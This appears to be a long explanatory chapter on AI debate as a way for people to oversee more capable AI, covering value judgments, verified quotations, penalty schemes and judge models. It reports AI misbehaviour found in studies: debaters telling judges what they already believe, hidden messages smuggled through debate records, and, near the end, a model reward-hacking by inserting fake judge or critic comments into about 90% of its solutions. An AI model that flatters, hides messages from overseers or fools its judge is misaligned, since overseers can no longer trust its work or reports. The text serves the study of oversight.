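Covert persuasion worked much less well than open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). In the experiment, 3,160 people received a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some people's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved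 them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone because it brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw the subject come up. The relevant passages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Even among people who received its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

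A debate judge has to read what the debaters write about the question in dispute, while the chatbot had to wait for an opening with these users. In this respect, judging is more like the open conversation, where the effect was large. Velez and colleagues also gave their chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and didn't train it on which messages worked, whereas debaters would learn from every verdict.

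### Work on security amplification today

There seems to be no current research under the name of security amplification. Some years after the proposal, a reader searched the forum LessWrong and found only one passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution from the previous three years. FAR.AI mentioned security amplification in passing in 2023.

Researchers still work on some of these concerns under other names. Irving's proposal to let Bob overturn a small share of human answers is also meant to protect against errors that nobody has located, though not to make them harder to find. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, studies how to predict what a system will do without assuming that it treats unfamiliar inputs like familiar ones. That research concerns the trained model rather than the people who supervise it.

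Christiano also suggested a simple test that wouldn't require AI. Researchers would pick an idea and ask a group of people to make decisions using meta-execution, while an adversary tried to expose one of them to the idea. His informal experiments with meta-execution made him more optimistic, but nobody appears to have published results from a test like this.

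## Value judgments that do not break down

The people who split up the grant agreement could combine their answers by comparing two years. Combining answers is harder when the question is what the city should do next. Suppose the state won't renew the grant and the city has to find $70 million. It could close two fire stations, which would save $7 million a year for ten years, or raise the same amount by charging each of its 200,000 households another $35 a year in property tax. Closing the stations would delay help for 40,000 people and, by the city's estimate, cause one additional death every two years. Debaters can narrow a dispute about any of these figures until a judge can check it, but somebody still has to decide which plan is better.

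### Three questions about the same plan

"Better" can mean at least three things here. A homeowner might ask an AI which plan they would prefer, the council might ask which plan is morally right, and the mayor might ask whether the staff's proposal is good work, all things considered.

The homeowner's question is the easiest to break down because the homeowner decides both what matters and how much. If they care only about their tax bill and how fast a fire engine would reach them, and can say how many dollars each minute of response time is worth, the question can be answered by estimating the two effects and taking a weighted sum. They can also reject the recommendation if it seems wrong. But *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) counts something as a person's values only if it guides their choices after suitable reflection, and nobody can ask the homeowner what they would say after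 thinking for as long as they liked.

No one has the same authority over what is morally right. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* distinguishes actions that people consider good from actions that are good in some universal sense, and notes that AI developers can't yet train for the second kind. At best, then, a debate could give the council the answer people would reach after reflection, and the paper predicts that people and cultures will still disagree at that point. Sub-answers could settle the matter among people who share a rule for combining them, but the paper cites research suggesting that people with different politics weigh the same basic moral considerations differently, which would mean they disagree about the rule itself.

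It can be easy to judge whether a piece of work is good overall even if nobody can break the judgment down. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of seeing whether a picture contains a bus, which nearly everyone gets right although few people could write down the criteria. The paper's concern is tasks that lack clear criteria and that people also get systematically wrong, such as deciding from a large body of research whether a new AI is scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). One sub-question might be how relevant an experiment on a different model is to the new one, and experts may disagree about that too.

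The answers are also hard to combine. Suppose ten studies each report a reassuring result that would be half as likely if the AI were scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent studies would lower the chance of scheming to about 1 in 1,000. If all ten depend on the same assumption and are either all right or all wrong, they count as one study, and the chance is still 1 in 3. A judge could correctly approve every study and still be badly wrong about the AI. An AI could pick out the few studies that matter most, but then the result depends on its choice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests having an AI write a few new studies that capture the findings of the larger body of research, and scoring them by how well another AI can predict the original conclusions from them.

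The question about scheming has a right answer, and everyone agrees on what they are trying to find out. People may disagree about the fire stations, however, even when they agree on every fact.

### Whether anyone can fix the weights

The argument that value judgments don't break down has three steps:

1. To settle a question from sub-answers, people need an aggregation rule that they accept.
2. On questions of value, people disagree about how much each consideration counts, and how much it counts changes from case to case.
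3. So no rule will do, and somebody has to judge the case as a whole.

The first step follows from what a valid breakdown is. The second makes two claims, and the fire stations illustrate both. Closing them would save $7 million a year and cause an average of one extra death every two years. Someone who would spend up to $10 million to prevent a death should favor closing them, and someone who would spend $20 million should favor the tax. A debate can show that the choice depends on whether preventing a death is worth more or less than $14 million. That narrows the question a great deal, but the judge can't look up what preventing a death is worth.

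The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends the other claim, which he calls holism about reasons. He argues that a fact that counts in favor of an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. In his example, if I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library. Similarly, suppose the city promised two neighborhoods that they would keep their fire stations. The promise is normally a reason to keep the stations. If the residents have since asked for a clinic instead, the promise may no longer matter. If council members made it in return for bribes, honoring it might be wrong.

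One could write these exceptions into the rule, though Dancy would expect there to be more. But a debate doesn't need a rule for every case. Alice only has to propose one for these two fire stations, and Bob can point out any exception that applies to them. The third step is therefore too strong. A person still has to certify Alice's rule, though. The debate means they don't have to study the budget, but they do have to decide whether she has given the promise, the deaths and the tax their proper weight, and that is hardly easier than deciding which plan is better.

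Some cases may have no right answer. Suppose the council can't decide between the plans, and then the tax falls from $35 to $34. If the plans had been equally good, this small improvement should have settled the matter, but it probably wouldn't. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, concludes from such cases that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls them "on a par". A rule that gives each plan a single score can't represent this, because if the scores were equal, the one-dollar cut would always decide. Chang thinks people can make one of these options the right choice for themselves by committing to it. If she is right, a judge who predicts the council's decision is not discovering which plan was already better.

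People also revise their weights when they see what those weights imply. John Rawls described moral reasoning as adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases to each other until they fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium. A council member might accept $10 million per life, realize that this would close the stations, find that unacceptable and raise the figure. In a tree of sub-questions, answers normally move only upward, but here the conclusion changes an answer further down. Bob can point out the conflict, but the person still has to decide whether to revise the figure or their reaction to the closures.

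*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* uses Rawls's term "reflective equilibrium" for the answer someone would give if they had all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time and awareness of all their biases. The paper warns that this idea may not be well defined for real people, whose moral judgments come from a mixture of reasoning, intuition and emotion. Two equally careful ways of helping the same person reflect might lead to different answers.

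### Majorities for every premise and against the conclusion

A scheme that divides work among many people can go wrong even if they all agree on the rule for deciding. Suppose three council members agree that the city should close the stations if and only if the added risk is acceptable and the tax would be unfair.

| Council member | Is the risk acceptable? | Would the tax be unfair? | Close the stations? |
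|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The council closes the stations if it votes on the two premises and applies its rule, but keeps them if it votes on the conclusion, even though nobody has made a mistake in logic. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions are logically connected in this way, no method of combining people's judgments always gives consistent answers if it allows every consistent set of views, treats everyone equally and applies the same rule to each question.

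The dilemma is a problem for the requirement that right sub-answers combine into a right answer. If the "right answer" to a question of value is whatever most people would say, the council's rule fails this requirement even though all three members accept it. A certifier who asked each member about the rule would be told it was fine.

In debate and amplification, different people will often answer different leaf claims. There are six ways to assign the two questions in the table to two different council members, and three of them end with the stations closing, although only one of the three members wants this. More premises widen the gap between the outcome and what people want. If a plan must meet ten conditions to be acceptable, and each of ten people thinks a different condition fails, then every condition has 90% support but nobody supports the plan, and people who each see only one condition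 can't notice this.

This matters less for questions of fact. If the ten conditions are claims about a bridge, each is either true or false, and it may be reasonable to trust a 90% majority of engineers on each one over their opinions of the whole bridge. The premises about the fire stations may have no right answer beyond the members' own views. If so, whether to count votes on the reasons or on the decision is a choice about how the city should govern itself. Debaters can also exploit this choice. A debater who wants to close the stations would split the question into its two premises, and the opponent would ask for a verdict on the whole.

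A simple precaution is to have the same person answer all the value questions in a dispute and to combine people's answers only at the end. This takes more of each person's time and loses some of the protection of showing people only fragments. HCH, which consists of copies of one person, also avoids conflicts between different people's values. But copies that see different parts of a case may still weigh the same consideration differently, as Dancy would expect.

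### Philosophical debates that don't end

Some disagreements about values might disappear if people thought about them for long enough, but Wei Dai doubts that people could tell when they had. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. It may work on any kind of problem, but it is very slow, and people have worked on some of these problems for thousands of years without a final answer.

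A proof can end a dispute in mathematics, but a philosophical debate may still be open however many rounds it runs, since somebody may always find another argument. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can revise its output at any time. The computer may eventually reach the right answer and stop revising, but someone watching it can't tell whether this has already happened.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed asking judges for their opinion after each statement as a partial check. If the judges' views still swing back and forth at the end, the debate hasn't worked. But a judge's view may stop changing only because the debaters have run out of arguments they know or want to mention.

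Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both as a result. He thinks an AI might learn to evaluate arguments as people do. But it has far fewer examples of people proposing good new ones, and it can't observe how their minds change. An AI that searches for whatever scores best with a fixed evaluator leaves out these changes, which may be how people eventually notice that an argument they liked was wrong.

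In an online discussion of these problems with Irving in 2025, Dai worried that debaters would ask judges new kinds of questions, which the judges would either answer confusedly or need a very long time to think about. He also argued that people readily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are hard to talk out of them. As evidence, he pointed to academic philosophers who contradict one another with great confidence and seldom change their minds. Dai hopes that people still make progress together over time, but he suspects the process is too fragile to withstand AI systems optimizing against it.

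Irving broadly agreed with the concern but thought it less likely to be decisive. He drew a comparison with physics before relativity, when physicists could say at which speeds they had tested Newton's theory, even though it is wrong at very high speeds. Debaters could likewise argue that a question lies outside the range where current ideas are reliable, even if the judge couldn't understand the better theory the AI systems had found. People would then get no answer to that question rather than a false one. Irving admitted that this approach limits what people can use AI for and would fail in a world where only those who act on the better theory can compete.

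In 1859 an astronomer reported that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, more than 50 years before Einstein explained why. Ethical theories also give results that look wrong, but philosophers disagree about whether to blame the theory or the intuition. Similarly, Dai noted that we can see formal theories of rational choice go wrong on some questions, but we can't say precisely where they are right.

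A commenter on Dai's essay suggested building a series of progressively better models of philosophical reasoning. If the models came to rate one another's answers acceptable, and also agreed with people who had reasoned under protected conditions, we could act on the answers most of the models endorsed. Dai replied that the models might all fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is more hopeful about AI philosophy but agrees that the biggest challenge is that people generally can't verify the answers.

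### Avoiding the hard questions

Overseers may not need to settle many philosophical questions to keep an AI safe. Suppose an AI advises a council to close the fire stations and leaves the expected deaths out of its summary. To decide whether the AI deceived the council, a judge has to find out whether it had an estimate of the deaths, whether it left the estimate out, and whether the council would have wanted to know. The first two questions are factual. The third involves values, but council members who disagree about taxes would give the same answer.

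Some cases are less clear. A one-page summary of a 300-page report must leave out nearly everything, and whether an omission is misleading depends on what the reader cares about. The judge can require the AI to mention anything that might be misleading to omit. This does little harm if it adds three sentences, but if the summary mentions everything, readers can miss the expected deaths just as they would if the summary omitted them. Even so, judging whether an AI has been open with the council seems much easier than judging what the council should do.

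Another participant in the 2025 discussion distinguished questions whose answers take a lot of work to find from questions that have no true answer, and put ethics in the second group. They agreed that people could waste most of the value of the future by deliberating badly about the second group, but considered this a separate problem from making debate work. The separation is convincing when the AI's job is to find bugs or report its own mistakes, but it doesn't help a council that asks an AI which plan to adopt.

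The council could also postpone the decision. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that an AI can be aligned without knowing the answer to every question, as long as it recognizes when an answer depends on disagreements between people. The AI can then choose something reasonable on any view or let people deliberate further. A driver whose brakes fail has to swerve left or right immediately, but the paper suggests that for long-term safety there will usually be a safe way to do nothing.

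Doing nothing isn't neutral, because the city still has to pay its pensions. It could take $7 million from its reserves and spend a year consulting residents, or charge the tax for one year, since ending a tax is easier than reopening a fire station. Either choice favors one side a little. Postponement is still useful because people who disagree about the final decision may well accept a temporary one.

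The AI has to recognize when it should postpone a judgment. Irving and colleagues would have judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the vacation debate, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank. Bob could try to beat her by naming an advantage of Bali, but he would fail if Alaska had an advantage that the judge found impossible to compare with it. If debaters could win by pleading ignorance about everything, people would soon notice that the system was useless. They might not notice if debaters confidently answered questions that they should have left open.

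Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that current AI agents can recognize hard choices, arguing that the structure of agents designed to optimize several objectives at once prevents them from identifying options that have no common measure. Wang also thinks that having a person step in is not enough in many settings. The argument about structure may not apply to language models debating in words. They can at least describe two options as hard to compare, though it is unclear whether they do so in the right cases.

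### Debating questions without right answers

Experiments on debate usually use questions with known answers, so that researchers can count how often the judge is right. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) instead used moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. The debaters were four AI models: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers asked each model about 300 scenarios five times and then again in different words. They kept the 145 on which every model gave the same answer when the wording changed.

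In some of the debates, a model read a description of the judge before choosing its side. The researchers wrote these descriptions to conflict with the model's own view. For example, a model that put duty before retribution might face a judge who favored vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favor, but they rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. So a debater that can choose its side on a question of value may tell judges what they already believe.

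The actual judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, told to be objective. All four debaters won more often when they defended their own view than when they argued against it. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without being shown who had written them or what the writer believed, it tended to rate the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest that models may argue more elaborately for views they don't hold, as people sometimes do when they lie.

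A simpler explanation fits both results. The judge may have shared the debaters' moral views and voted for those views however well either side argued. It chose the same side of a scenario in about 85% of repeated debates, even though the debaters changed, and the researchers think its prior beliefs played a substantial role. If so, the experiment mainly shows that a judge who already agrees with you is easier to persuade. Even if sincere debaters do have an advantage, it helps only when their moral views are good.

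The experiment had no human judges, and without right answers it couldn't measure accuracy. Ratings of the debaters don't solve this problem. In Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues' *This House Debates AI*, a language model faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 formal debates, and five people rated each debate, choosing a winner and scoring 11 aspects of it. Such ratings can show who argued better, but that debater may have been defending the worse position.

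Researchers can still test some value judgments by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an experiment in which economists answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 resumes, some with typically white names and others with typically African American names. The names significantly changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants each employer should have called, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't decide it. The paper proposes adding a few steps of debate to such decisions to see whether the effect of the name shrinks. This would reveal one kind of bias without anyone having to settle what makes a good employee. However, a judge who ignored the names might still choose people for the wrong qualities.

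## Claims about the world that a judge cannot check

In some disputes, the judge knows exactly which fact would decide the matter but has no way to find it out. In the holiday debate described by Irving and colleagues, whether Bali wins depends on the last statement, that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Anyone can understand that claim, but the judge cannot check it by rereading it, and it contains no smaller steps to examine.

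Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the evidence the debaters reveal can't be a lie. There is no point in debating whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees it.

But the judge may not need to see much. In the cat picture game, each debater can show the judge one pixel. If Alice lies about a pixel's color, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, he is in effect admitting that she told the truth, so she can describe many pixels without revealing any. A check can therefore keep debaters honest even if nobody carries it out.

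What that check could be depends on the kind of fact in dispute. The claim about expedited service could lead to any of these:

| Kind of claim | In the holiday debate | What could replace the judge's own check |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | The passport office advertises a two-week service | A verified quotation |
| Fact an experiment could establish | Most applications sent this month take two weeks | A search or measurement made for the judge |
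| Future outcome | This passport will arrive before the flight | A reward paid once the outcome is known |
| Fact that left no evidence | A clerk promised two weeks in an unrecorded phone call | Nothing |

Debaters can gain by proving one kind of claim and letting the judge infer another. Bob may prove that the passport office advertises two-week processing, and the judge may conclude that this passport will arrive on time. Alice then has to point out that offices miss their targets, and the judge has to decide how much that matters.

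### Stories hidden from the judge

Researchers have tested verified quotation in several experiments whose main purpose was to learn whether people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves. This was hard to test with the AI systems of the time. Irving and colleagues had suggested using debaters who know more than the judge in place of debaters who think better, so researchers gave the debaters a text and hid it from the judge.

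Most of these experiments used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. The texts were mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, so judges couldn't answer from general knowledge. One question is about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them to bounty hunters.

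The first two experiments found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. Short excerpts supporting each answer made the workers more accurate, but adding a written argument for each answer didn't help further. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added rebuttals and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. In both experiments, judges could look at the story for a limited time, so they didn't have to rely on the debaters.

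In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the whole story from the judge. Their 19 participants included 12 students from New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software verified as exact. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. In consultancy, the adviser had twice as much space and argued for the wrong answer half the time.

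In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters with both human and model judges. A program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly, and the researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Experiment | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
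|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human debaters, human judges | 50 (chance) | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 debaters, human judges | 50 (chance) | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, human judges | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, model judges | 48 | 54 | 76 |

The ten-point difference in the first row comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies and is only just statistically significant. GPT-4 seems to have been too weak for the second comparison to be informative. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and it lied less convincingly as a single adviser. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Human advisers who lied fooled the judge 40% of the time, and the AI models that now out-argue elite debaters would probably do so at least that often.

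### Whether quotations or opponents help the judge

Khan and colleagues tested model judges with arguments alone, with quotations alone, and with both. The judges were most accurate with quotations alone. They were least accurate with arguments alone, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. This fits the 2022 finding that excerpts helped people and arguments didn't. Khan and colleagues also point out that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

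In the detective-story experiment from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, only an instruction kept the debaters from doing this. An instruction may be enough for models following a prompt, but relying on one would be much riskier with debaters trained to win.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, debate beat consultancy while showing the judge less text. Debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average, or fewer than 1,000 characters, while consultancies revealed 5.8%. The opposing debater seems to have helped by quoting what the other side left out. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge erred at least partly because they couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

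An opponent also helps with claims that no quotation can prove. In the debate about the alien ship, one side said that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge can't confirm this from a few excerpts, but a single quotation would refute it, so the claim is probably true if the opponent can't produce one. This inference is reliable only if the opponent is good at finding evidence. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story.

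Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate still helps when judges can see everything the debaters can. They used nine sets of questions and several AI models as judges. Three of the sets came with an article that only the debaters could read, and on these, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than answering without the article. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, judges and debaters had the same information. On these, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone, and it made judges less accurate on text questions when they were the same model as the debaters. Debate still did better on average than consultancy, which is a weak baseline.

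Even in the experiments that used a hidden article, every judge did best when given the article to read. So if a judge can read a document, providing it is better than holding a debate about it. These experiments are therefore better evidence about how to get facts to a judge than about whether the judge can follow reasoning beyond their own ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also cites this limitation of hidden text.

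Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the AI argues for the answer it believes. With a single adviser, judges were about equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen correctly or not. In debates, judges noticed wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more right ones.

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a co-author of the 2023 study described a follow-up. Khan and colleagues' model judge had accepted the single adviser's answer about 90% of the time, so the researchers trained a better-calibrated judge as well as a model to debate. As the trained debaters improved, the judge became more accurate. More recent experiments, such as those in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), have gone back to judges who see the whole problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that extra rounds help more when the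 judge is weaker.

### What a verified quotation leaves open

A simple program can check that a quotation matches its source, but not that it supports the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI models 222 medical questions and told them to support each claim with a word-for-word quotation from clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 gave accurate quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. The best model fully supported 78.3%. Most of the quotations that fell short of full support still supported part of the claim. Searching the same guidelines again raised Claude Opus 5's figure to 85.1%, so better evidence was often available.

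A quotation can also mislead by leaving out what comes after it. Suppose Bob quotes "Expedited service takes two weeks" from the passport office's website, where the next sentence adds that the two weeks begin when the office has received every document. Alice can quote that sentence, but the judge still has to work out what the two sentences together mean for this traveler. Model judges may handle such cases poorly. The instructions in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) include a separate verdict for claims that are literally true but leave out context that would change the impression, and the study found that model judges use such verdicts too rarely.

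In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these tasks. Two AI models proposed quotations for or against a claim, and a program checked that they were accurate. Another model decided what each quotation established, without being told which side it was meant to support, and the program worked out the verdict from these decisions. The system gave no verdict on almost half of the 300 claims, and its verdicts on the rest were right 77% to 81% of the time.

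The source may also be wrong. In the QuALITY experiments, the story settles the question by definition, but a passport office's website may be out of date. Deciding which sources count requires another human judgment, though people can make it once and apply it to thousands of debates.

### Searches and measurements

If no trustworthy document settles the question, someone can look for new evidence. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), one AI debater searches a fixed collection of documents and the other searches the live web. If they can't agree, a third model judges the claim using the debate and everything they retrieved. The judge no longer has to trust the debaters' descriptions of their sources, but the debaters still choose what to search for.

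To limit this freedom, the debaters could agree on a test before anyone knows the result. For example, they could ask the passport office how long 200 randomly chosen applications from last month took. If 150 took two weeks or less, the share is about 75%, give or take six percentage points. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports, but has to trust whoever collected the figures and accept that last month is a good guide to this one. Only the fact still in dispute at the end of the debate needs measuring, which helps when measurements are expensive, but not much when the one needed is a five-year medical trial.

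*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that the oracle in doubly-efficient debate can represent search results or sensor readings as well as human judgment. A fast sensor could supply the millions of answers the protocol may need, but a passport office would be too slow.

Holland and colleagues are mainly concerned with what debaters can communicate while staying accurate enough to win. Because the verifier tolerates small errors in Alice's predictions, she can report slightly high numbers if some unrelated fact is true and slightly low ones if it is false. A single report reveals almost nothing about that fact, but the total information grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The verdict is still correct, but the record also contains a message that nobody requested or checked. Holland and colleagues suggest having the opponent look for small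 errors in the same direction across several rounds. Their analysis measures how much information the record contains, so it doesn't show whether a human judge would notice the message or be influenced by it.

### Rewards after the outcome

Nobody can quote or measure whether this particular passport will arrive before the flight. But the designers can wait, see what happens, and then reward or penalize the debater who made the claim. They don't need to check every claim. Suppose they later check 5% of claims chosen at random, a successful lie gains 1 point, and a debater who is caught gets a penalty of $L$ instead. Lying doesn't pay if

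$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times L < 0,$$

which means that $L$ must be greater than 19.

This assumes that the debater knows the claim is false, but forecasts are usually uncertain. If a debater thinks the claim is false with probability $f$, and the designers check a share $p$ of claims, making the claim has negative expected value when $L$ exceeds $1/(pf) - 1$.

| Share of claims checked | Penalty that deters a certain lie | Penalty that deters a 50% guess | Penalty that deters a claim 90% likely to be true |
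|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 19 |
| 5% | 19 | 39 | 199 |
| 1% | 99 | 199 | 999 |

With 5% of claims checked, a penalty of 20 would deter a debater from making claims it knows are false, but the debater could still gain by claiming that a passport will arrive when the chance is only even. A penalty of 100 would deter that bluff and still allow claims that the debater is 90% sure of. Above 199, even a debater that is 90% sure would do better to say nothing.

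For forecasts, the designers could ask debaters for probabilities instead. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, and the designers could score debaters the same way. If the passport has a 60% chance of arriving in time, a debater who says 60% scores −0.97 on average, and one who says 90% scores −1.42. The scores also have to count enough that a debater loses more by exaggerating than it gains in the debate.

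Checking later also reduces human work. For 1,000 claims, people would carry out 50 investigations, but each might require much more care than an ordinary verdict, because a mistake could heavily penalize an honest debater.

The calculation no longer holds if debaters can tell which claims people will be able to check. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 claims can never be checked. All 50 checks then fall on the other 600, and debaters can lie about the 400 without risking a penalty. The original holiday question partly has this problem, because if the traveler goes to Bali, nobody will ever find out whether they would have enjoyed Alaska more.

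Developers can penalize a model once the outcome shows that its claim was false, but some decisions can't wait for the outcome. A false claim about how long a passport takes might ruin a vacation, whereas a false claim that a drug is safe could kill people before anyone penalizes the model. If an AI lies about whether it is safe to give it control of important systems, there may be nobody left in a position to penalize it. Forecasts about pensions ten years from now pose a milder problem, because developers will have replaced the model long before they know the answer. They could train it on forecasts that resolve within weeks and hope that it is equally honest about longer ones, but a capable model may recognize the difference.

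Forged evidence also weakens the checks. If a debater can fake a delivery record well enough to fool four out of five investigations, checking 5% of claims catches no more lies than checking 1% would with no forgery, and the penalty for a certain lie has to exceed 99. No penalty is large enough to deter the lie if the forgery always works.

### When there is no evidence

When a fact has left no evidence, a debate can only show which side is more persuasive. Indirect clues count as evidence. If two debaters disagree about an unrecorded phone call, for example, the judge may find that one account fits better with the office being closed at the time. Without any such clue, rewarding either side teaches the debaters to sound convincing, so it is better to declare a draw and leave the debate out of the training data.

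Judges don't always recognize that they lack evidence. In one test, Pavlíček and colleagues gave their fact-checking systems passages written for other claims instead of the relevant ones. The systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have been right because the models remembered the answers from training, but nobody could have confirmed them from the passages.

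People can often prevent this by making a record beforehand. The traveler can ask the clerk to confirm the two weeks by email. Developers can log every file an AI agent opens, so that a judge can check if the agent later says it read the grant agreement. But somebody has to foresee which facts people will dispute, and the developers have to keep the log where the agent can't change it.

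## Models that stand in for the human judge

Even if every disputed fact is on record, people can't judge enough debates to train a model. In one fairly small experiment in 2026, AI debaters held 512 debates at each training step, and a run lasted about 100 steps and cost about $250 in computing. If a person needed ten minutes per verdict, judging one run would take more than 8,500 hours, or over four working years.

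The length of what a judge must read is also a problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, notes that an AI agent's work on a single task can run to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read.

With a model giving the verdicts, the DeepMind team expects people to design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. People can also write instructions for the judge model or, as Irving and colleagues proposed, label a sample of debates to train it.

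In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained judge models to imitate a stronger "gold-standard" judge, and found that the models needed to see its reasoning as well as its verdicts to become good judges. Models trained against these judges then scored well with the gold-standard judge by learning to write adversarial outputs, which also fooled the judges in widely used benchmarks. Developers who test one judge model against another can therefore miss errors that the two share.

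### Training against a weaker judge

RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts provide the reward. The DeepMind experiment, published in August 2026, tested whether adding an opponent makes those verdicts harder to exploit. It used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, but the debaters and the judge never saw the answers. Each debate went like this:

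1. Alice solves a problem. The judge sees her written solution but not her private reasoning.
2. Bob, the same model with different instructions, writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. If six of the eight votes favor Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Training then adjusts the model they share.

Alice and Bob were a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without Bob, and with rewards based on the true answers.

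| Source of the reward | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's critiques | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. That is a gain of only two percentage points, based on four runs with Bob and three without. The researchers note that their statistics overstate how certain the difference is, because the analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

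The results after the peak matter more, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that keeps accuracy high even if they train too long. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, which is known as reward hacking. With Bob, her accuracy stayed close to its peak.

The researchers also measured how well the judge's verdicts correlated with the truth, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. This correlation fell steadily without Bob but stayed stable for much longer with him.

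Alice's main trick without Bob was to add comments written as if they came from the judge or from Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A trick like this works on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skill depends more on the particular problem. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the data, Alice's ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than her ability to find correct answers. They warn that even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore have a large effect.

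### The limit on Bob's critiques

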